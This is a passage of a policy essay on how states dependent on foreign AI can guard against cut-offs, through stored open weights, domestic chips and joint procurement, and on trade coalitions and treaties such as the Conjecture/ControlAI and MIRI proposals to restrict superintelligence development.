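**Domestic hardware.** A state can buy or rent enough chips on its own territory to run important models there. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost for government and critical infrastructure at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, far below the cost of training a frontier model. This protects A against the loss of a foreign data centre or an internet connection, provided A has models to run on the chips.

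If the model is closed and the firm in B has installed it under licence, A still partly depends on B. The firm cannot switch off a copy on a disconnected machine, but its licence may require A to stop using the model when the contract ends, and updates would stop. B's government could also block the installation. Sending weights abroad is much closer to an ordinary export than answering a question over the internet, so an American ban on such installations would have a stronger legal basis than the June order did.

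The hardware also has foreign suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a survey of national AI projects in which about 70% had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. According to the survey, a national data centre often replaces dependence on an American cloud company with dependence on another part of the American industry. But a state that can't buy new chips can keep using its old ones for years, whereas it would lose access to an online model immediately.

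**Open-weight reserves.** Stored open weights are the best protection against a sudden cut-off, because neither the developer nor any government can withdraw a file that A has saved. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep the weights on their own machines instead of relying on a hosting website. They also want regular tests in which important services switch to the reserve model.

Large open models need expensive hardware. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 accelerators, which are specialised AI chips. Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for a frontier cluster imply a cost of $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, including the surrounding equipment, so a group of 64 would cost about $2 million to $3 million. A budget of $100 million would buy roughly 30 to 50 groups. That might be enough for the security teams of a medium-sized country's government and power grid, but not for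 all its companies.

A reserve also becomes outdated. Suppose A stores an open model that is four months behind the frontier, and both producer states then stop releasing weights and close their online services to A. After a year, A's model is 16 months behind, while attackers using stolen accounts may have a newer one. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore call a trailing capability "a floor, not parity". They note that many defensive tasks, such as sorting logs and deciding what to patch first, do not need a frontier model.

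Political pressure could affect the reserve too. In July 2026 the US government was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, and a coalition that included Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta argued publicly for open weights. If the United States required its allies to give up Chinese models, American policy could govern both an ally's main supply and its fallback. This is another reason to store models early, although a government that had promised the United States not to use them could hardly rely on them openly.

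**Joint procurement.** Countries that buy together can ask for better prices, longer notice and more places in a trusted-access programme than each could alone. A developer might reasonably refuse to vet the cybersecurity agencies of thirty small countries separately but agree to serve one shared centre. Pooling also makes hardware affordable for states that could not fill a data centre by themselves.

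Buying jointly does not change the law the supplier must obey. The EU bought COVID-19 vaccines jointly, and in early 2021 AstraZeneca delivered far fewer doses than expected. The EU went to court and, months later, won only part of what it wanted. If an export order prevented delivery of AI, joint buyers would be in a weaker position than the EU was, because the developer would have a better excuse than production problems.

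**Chip-industry assets.** A few states could offer or withhold something that the producer state needs. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that these states bring Taiwan's chip factories or ASML's lithography machines into negotiations over access. Because an embargo would be costly for the Dutch, they could more easily keep a promise to continue supply than carry out a threat to stop it. But the promise has value in a negotiation only if the other side thinks the supply might otherwise stop.

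An embargo on chip-making machines also works too slowly to keep a hospital running after a sudden cut-off, although the threat of one might help end a long cut-off. An embargo does little when the developer itself refuses access, unless the government is willing to pressure the company.

**A jointly built frontier model.** Leicht, the analyst who doubts that middle powers will enforce strict market rules, estimates that a joint frontier effort would cost about $500 billion over four years. The annual cost of $125 billion would be somewhat more than half of the EU's annual budget. The EU's InvestAI programme aims to mobilise about €200 billion, mostly from private investors. According to estimates cited by The Decoder, the four biggest American technology companies could spend a combined $700 billion on AI in 2026.

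A group of rich countries could afford this sum, which is well under 1% of the EU's economic output each year. Other obstacles may be harder to overcome than raising the money. The group would need to recruit researchers who now work for American laboratories and agree on where to build. Electricity costs about twice as much in Europe as in America. The planned "gigafactories" would have about 100,000 processors each, while one American site already has about 550,000.

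Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, shows how late a government-led project can be. European governments began planning it in the late 1990s, and it offered its first services in December 2016. It was still useful because GPS had not changed much in the meantime, but a frontier model that arrived even two years late would no longer be at the frontier.

The project would remain vulnerable to US restrictions, because its chips would depend on American technology. Partners might also lose access to the model they helped pay for. If France hosted a model funded partly by Japan and Canada, a future French government might cut them off. Giving every partner a copy of the weights would reduce that risk, but more copies would make theft more likely.

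A coalition could spend less by building a model that lags behind the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, matching the performance of a $1 billion training run would cost about $125 million two years later, before any savings from better chips. A coalition could afford to stay two years behind, and it would have a model whose origins it knew, but it would gain little else from the expense while good open-weight models remain available.

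### The argument against shutting foreign suppliers out

Salla's proposal to reserve much of the market for European technology goes further than any of these remedies, because Europe would give up foreign products before anyone cut off its access to them. The objection is that this would weaken European buyers, since companies would have to use worse models every day to avoid occasionally losing access to better ones.

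Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the foreign models save A's economy €10 billion a year compared with the best domestic ones. A 19-day interruption would cost A about €0.5 billion of those savings, while excluding the foreign models would cost it €10 billion every year. On this measure, exclusion would be worthwhile only if the interruption were close to permanent.

The comparison leaves out some of the damage. A sudden cut-off also breaks whatever people have built on the model, and Woodward and Rogoyski mention businesses whose work stopped halfway through a task in June. It could come at the worst moment, such as during a cyberattack or a dispute with B's government. These harms justify a reserve for services that cannot stop, but they don't justify denying a better translation tool to a travel agency that can survive two weeks of disruption.

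If A excludes the firm in B, the firm also has less reason to take A's side against a cut-off, and A loses an ally. Anthropic, for example, argued against the June order from the first evening but could not prevent it.

Those who favour European suppliers reply that a domestic developer needs customers to pay for its research, and may never find them if a better American product is always available. Europe would not have built Galileo, its satellite navigation system, if it had compared only the price of a GPS receiver with the price of a satellite. They argue that a buyer who always takes the best current offer ends up with no alternative, and so no influence over the terms.

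A government can support an alternative without closing the market, by buying from domestic suppliers or paying for models in languages that foreign firms neglect. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adapting an open model to a national language costs less than $10 million. They recommend that important organisations use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer states, with an open-weight model as a fallback. This costs more than using one supplier, and it is difficult for a country that has promised the US government that it will avoid Chinese technology.

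Another objection is that all this preparation responds to an aberration. The June export order lasted less than three weeks, applied only to Anthropic, and followed a long quarrel between the company and the Trump administration. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought limits on their use for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Some observers saw the June order as further punishment.

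If they are right, this should not reassure buyers much, because a country could lose a model over a dispute that has nothing to do with it. Woodward and Rogoyski also expect governments to reuse a tool that has worked. The United States has not issued a second order as broad as the one in June, so their prediction remains untested. But keeping stored weights and some hardware, the main protections against another such order, is cheap enough to be worthwhile even if one is unlikely.

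The strongest alternative use of the money is ordinary security. Woodward and Rogoyski think a poorer state gets more protection from fixing the familiar weaknesses that AI-run attacks exploit than from training its own model. A country with a small budget should probably fix those weaknesses first, then store a good open model and test whether its hospitals and power companies can run on it.

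## Coalitions that use market access as pressure

Most dependent states have markets too small to matter to a frontier developer. But together they buy most of what American developers sell abroad, so some researchers want them to form a coalition. Its members would refuse AI services from any country that had not accepted an agreed set of rules, and perhaps also goods made with that country's AI. As more countries joined, those that stayed out would lose more customers.

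### When joining pays

Country A has to compare what it loses by staying out with what it loses by joining. Outside the coalition, it can no longer sell certain goods and services to members. Inside, it has to follow the common rules and do without AI from non-members. Leaving aside the benefits of safer AI, A does better to join only if

earnings from the affected exports × members' share of those exports > cost of the rules + value of the AI given up.

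In a hypothetical case, A earns €10 billion a year from such exports. The rules cost it €1 billion a year, and doing without American and Chinese models costs another €3 billion. A gains from joining if members buy more than 40% of the exports. If the United States joined and A could keep using American models, giving up the Chinese ones might cost only €0.5 billion, and the share needed would fall to 15%.

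Such a coalition can grow by itself, because each country that joins increases the members' share of the market and gives the next country more reason to join. But it is hardest to start without a producer state, because the first members give up the best models while the coalition still has little to offer or threaten other countries with. Country B makes its own models, so by joining it would instead give up its developers' freedom to build what they like.

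### What made the Montreal Protocol work

The best-known precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members stopped importing these chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They also agreed to ban imports of some products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

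The trade measures worked partly because members controlled the supply. The United States, home to the largest CFC producer, DuPont, had pushed for the treaty, and companies in member states were developing the substitutes. A country that stayed out risked losing access to both CFCs and their substitutes. The treaty could take effect only once its members accounted for two-thirds of world consumption, which was hardly possible without the United States. In an AI coalition without the United States and China, non-members would control the supply, so trade measures would risk cutting members off from it.

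The product was also easier to replace than an AI model. Manufacturers could redesign refrigerators to use another chemical, and DuPont could earn money selling that chemical. A bank that gives up the best American model has to use an older or weaker one, and if it also has to avoid Chinese open weights, it has few good models left. American developers would have no substitute to sell to the coalition unless they could offer a version that met its rules.

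Customs officers enforcing the ozone treaty could test a canister for CFCs or look up a refrigerator on a list. AI services don't pass through customs, but coalition members could order companies on their territory not to sell them. Goods made with AI are much harder to control. The treaty's members considered a similar ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents, and concluded in 1993 that it was not feasible. A foreign program written with a forbidden model would raise the same difficulty.

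Poorer countries also received ten extra years to phase out CFCs, and in 1990 the richer members agreed to set up a fund to pay for converting those countries' factories. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after these offers, so it is difficult to say how much the trade measures achieved by themselves. The trade measures probably mattered more to South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators and joined in 1992. An AI coalition could copy the fund fairly easily, for example by sharing computing power, but it could not copy the members' control of supply unless a producer state joined.

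### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the first detailed design of this kind for AI. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries after checking whether they had written the common standards into law and whether their regulators could enforce them. The national regulators would then supervise the companies.

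In one version of the standards, a country would have to license models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, firms that use large amounts of computing power, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The firms would have to submit information before they trained a model. Data centres could not rent chips to an unlicensed firm. A small country without experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, although it would still have to punish violations itself.

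Members would ban imports of products whose supply chain includes AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export chips and other inputs to those countries. Existing trade law on production methods leaves some room for such bans if members apply them even-handedly.

A firm in country B can avoid the EU AI Act by never selling its strongest model in Europe. A scheme that certifies countries closes this gap, because B could lose its certification if it let the firm train the model without a licence. Every exporter in B whose products contain B's AI would then have a reason to want the firm regulated. But the scheme doesn't cover military and intelligence projects, so B could exempt its most capable project by putting it under military authority.

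International bodies already audit countries in other industries. American officials can bar a country's airlines if its safety oversight falls short of International Civil Aviation Organization standards. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Trager and colleagues report that the share of countries complying with the task force's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but they acknowledge that the effect on money laundering is hard to measure.

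Some research has found that treaties enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because governments may be more willing to accept such enforcement when they already agree on the aim. The rules on aviation and money laundering also benefit from having the United States as a powerful enforcer, and a coalition trying to put pressure on the United States would not have its help.

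A member may be reluctant to enforce a trade ban that hurts its own companies, and in most treaties each country would rather leave the punishment of violators to others. To address this, Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement of the bans a condition of certification, so that a country that failed to enforce them would itself lose access to the other members' markets. Such an agreement would be harder to launch, and they warn that the departure of a few key markets could lead others to leave.

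In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack think that their regime could begin with a few major players, whose trade policies would then encourage others to join. But the design assumes that the states with leading AI companies have begun to regulate them. If the United States stayed out, members would in principle have to refuse most new American software as well as chatbots, because American companies now use AI to write so much of their code. Few governments would do that. A ban limited to AI services would be cheaper and easier to enforce, but it would put less pressure on the US government.

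### The Conjecture and ControlAI proposal

In late 2025 the AI safety company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI proposed a treaty to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people at practically everything. Middle powers could start the treaty without American or Chinese cooperation. The two groups argue that middle powers cannot win a race to build ASI, and that those which ally with the winner can only hope it will respect their independence.

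Members would restrict imports of AI services from non-members and control exports of hardware and software for AI. The treaty would also define dangerous kinds of AI research and attach a penalty to each. If a country outside the system pursued more and more dangerous research, members would respond in steps:

1. tighter export controls
2. sanctions on particular targets
3. broad embargoes
4. complete economic isolation

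All members would impose each penalty together, which is meant to make the response predictable and spread any retaliation across the coalition. The pressured states could end the penalties by accepting a separate system of inspections to verify that nobody was developing ASI.

In extreme cases, the treaty would treat dangerous AI research as an imminent threat comparable to an armed attack, and members could claim a right of self-defence. This would stretch international law considerably, because the UN Charter recognises self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and many lawyers extend it to an imminent attack, but training a model is neither. A treaty among middle powers also cannot take away the rights of countries that have not signed it, so the United States or China would regard a strike on a data centre as an act of war.

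The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Countries could sign before then without facing retaliation for measures too weak to achieve anything. Conjecture and ControlAI expect membership to become more attractive once the treaty is in effect, until each superpower sees that it could isolate its rival by joining first.

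### Which countries could reach both thresholds

The EU nearly reaches the economic threshold by itself. Asialink's *The promise of a middle-power alliance* notes that the EU's economy is larger than China's at current prices. But the EU falls far short of the population threshold of roughly 1.65 billion people. The table uses rounded 2025 estimates of output from the International Monetary Fund and of population from the United Nations.

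| Coalition | Share of world output | Share of world population | Reaches both |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 18% | 5% | No |
| EU and UK | 21% | 6% | No |
| EU, UK, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
| EU and India | 22% | 23% | Yes |
| The six in the third row, plus Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan | 34% | 21% | Yes |
| India, Japan, UK, Canada, Brazil, Mexico, South Korea, Australia and Indonesia | 20% | 29% | Yes, barely |
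| Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan | 7% | 3% | No |

Among all countries except the United States and China, the economic threshold is harder to meet than the population threshold. These countries have about 57% of world output and 79% of world population, so a coalition needs more than a third of their output but only about a quarter of their people. The population threshold is harder, however, for the countries most likely to sign, which are rich democracies with most of the regulators and much of the interest in AI safety. Six of the largest, counting the EU as one, have less than half the people they need.

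India's participation alone would solve the problem, but India would be hard to win over. It has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory, and it wants foreign investment in its own AI industry. Without India, the rich countries would need several large developing countries, whose governments might reasonably ask what they would get in return for giving up cheap AI.

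The thresholds also measure leverage poorly. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan fall far short of both, but they control more of the chip supply chain than any other group of dependent states. The EU and India meet both thresholds but would control only the Dutch part of that supply chain. A threshold based on control over chip production, like the ozone treaty's threshold based on CFC consumption, would better indicate whether members could enforce the agreement.

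A minimum coalition that used only its market access could delay development by roughly six weeks. This estimate assumes that Anthropic's foreign revenue is spread across countries other than the United States and China in proportion to their economic output. A coalition with 20% of world output would then account for about 35% of that foreign revenue, or 12% of Anthropic's total revenue. The delay follows from the earlier formula if spending falls in proportion to revenue and otherwise triples each year. Rich countries probably spend a larger share of their output on AI, which would lengthen the delay, but the coalition would still need its export controls and sanctions to come close to stopping development.

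### An agreement between the producer states

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned about superintelligence, wants to begin with the producer states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The two would be the first members of the agreement's governing council, and other states with power over AI development could join later.

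The agreement limits development directly by prohibiting training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requiring approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk, and training DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the agreement's limit. People could keep using existing models. The limits might change during negotiations because, as Scher and colleagues admit, nobody knows how much computing power would produce a dangerous system.

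To verify the limits, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and move them into monitored facilities. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside these facilities. Inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones, which at first would require constant physical access. A government that stored a large open model as a reserve would also have to accept monitoring, because running the model takes more than the equivalent of 16 H100s.

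Limits on computing power become less effective as researchers find better training methods, so the agreement also bans some AI research. This ban is much harder to verify than limits on the chips in a data centre. Members would check compliance through interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers. The ban would also apply to members' citizens abroad, to keep researchers from moving to a country outside the agreement.

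The reason to start with the United States and China is that either could undermine an agreement made without it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in perhaps six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Market access has only a supporting role in MIRI's plan, which relies mainly on denying chips to non-members. If the United States, China and their allies acted together, no other country could produce state-of-the-art AI chips. MIRI suggests banning AI services from non-members mainly to keep less careful companies there from undercutting those in member states. Members would also get access to shared computing clusters for useful applications, and poorer members would get help with the cost of monitoring.

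Such a coalition would have the control over supply that made the Montreal Protocol effective, but it would have to persuade the two countries with the most to lose. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections could expose secrets, and that the political will does not yet exist. The Conjecture and ControlAI treaty is meant to help create that will by pressuring the superpowers to accept an inspection system like MIRI's. The two plans are therefore complementary, although the treaty might also make the United States less willing to discuss MIRI's plan.

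### Objections and replies

Members of a coalition without the United States would have strong reasons to leave it. Washington could offer one of them lower tariffs or early access to a new model, and that country's companies would then have better AI than their competitors in the other member states. The first to leave would gain the most. The ozone treaty created the opposite incentive, because a country that left would have lost its suppliers.

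The first version of the Conjecture and ControlAI proposal did not address this objection, and one of its authors has accepted that it is a good one. He suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect, which would make leaving less attractive but would also deter cautious governments from joining. He also argued that the coalition needs members who are deeply convinced of the danger, because a government that believes ASI could destroy or permanently subjugate its country will not accept that risk in return for a tariff cut. He is probably right, but very few governments hold that belief today.

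Retaliation is a related problem because members could agree to share the losses, but Washington would choose where to retaliate. It could threaten one country's car exports and another's military protection, and money from the other members could make up for lost car sales more easily than it could replace American troops. The coalition would have to decide in advance how to compensate the worst-hit members. The ozone treaty's fund suggests this is possible for ordinary economic losses.

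Critics also think the coalition would come too late. If American or Chinese leaders believed that ASI was a few years away and would give them a decisive advantage, they might accept enormous losses to get it. Conjecture and ControlAI concede that even complete economic isolation could then fail, which is why they want countries to act early and keep stronger measures in reserve. The author also replies that severe economic measures could slow the programmes and give middle powers time to strengthen their military deterrence. But the more the plan depends on force, the fewer countries will join early, when trade measures would have the best chance of working.

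Leicht thinks the plan is politically hopeless. He says it demands full commitment with no way to back out, and calls it "an outright impossible sell" to such different governments. He reads it as a threat to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure. He credits Conjecture and ControlAI with honesty, because he agrees that influencing development from outside would require something this drastic. He also fears that publicising such plans makes even modest treaties harder to reach.

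His judgement seems right for the full proposal, with its embargoes and claimed right of self-defence. It is less convincing for coalitions that demand less. If members required the same safety tests before a model went on sale, developers could comply at modest cost, and members would not have to give up the models. Each member would risk less by joining and could withdraw more easily. Trager and colleagues describe a similar option, a club of aligned countries that sets its own standards. They expect it to be quicker to set up but less legitimate to countries outside it. Such a club might make models safer, but it would not stop developers from creating a capability.

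### Where the talks stand

Governments are discussing international oversight of AI, but so far they have not discussed the trade measures these plans rely on. At the G7 summit in June 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules, and OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed an international testing forum. No binding commitments followed (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*).

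Canada has made the most concrete proposal. After the American order that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Prime Minister Mark Carney compared reliance on a few AI models to the systemic risks of the 2008 financial crisis (Stan (2026), in *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*). In September he suggested a "technology stability" body modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the body would evaluate AI models before release (The Canadian Press (2026), in *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*).

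The Financial Stability Board's recommendations are not legally binding, and its members carry them out through their own laws. An AI board of the same kind could help regulators agree on tests, but each country would decide whether to keep an untested model off its market. The board would be more useful to a coalition if members promised to refuse models it had not evaluated, which would amount to a common market rule.

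Canada's willingness to lead is uncertain. Solomon had earlier said that Canada would not act alone if the United States and China were uninterested in AI governance, according to the news site paNOW. When reporters asked in September whether Canada was leading the effort to create the board, he pointed to domestic legislation and to $150 million for the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*, 2026). By 3 December he sounded more determined and told reporters that countries needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

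Other countries have shown some interest. The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) describes a joint statement by Canada and 19 other countries at the UN General Assembly in September, while the United States was rejecting any push to regulate the technology. But signing a statement is easy, so it is weak evidence of which of the 20 countries would refuse American products.

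The EU renewed its push for a global pact in November, after Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress. According to Uuk's summary of a *Financial Times* report, the EU hopes a weakened President Trump and public anger at technology companies will make agreement more likely. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees an opportunity in working with Congress but expects it to take time. Virkkunen is raising the issue through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The open letter calling for full enforcement of the AI Act also asks the EU to support Canada's board.

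Congress could help by passing rules similar to those other countries want, but it cannot negotiate a pact in place of the president, and a formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The election therefore improves the chances of similar national laws more than those of a treaty.

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some joint guardrails were needed, but gave no details. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI under human control. Neither leader announced limits on training or inspections of data centres, both of which MIRI's proposed agreement would require. Even a modest deal on testing would still change dependent states' incentives, because they could adopt the same tests without losing access to either country's models.
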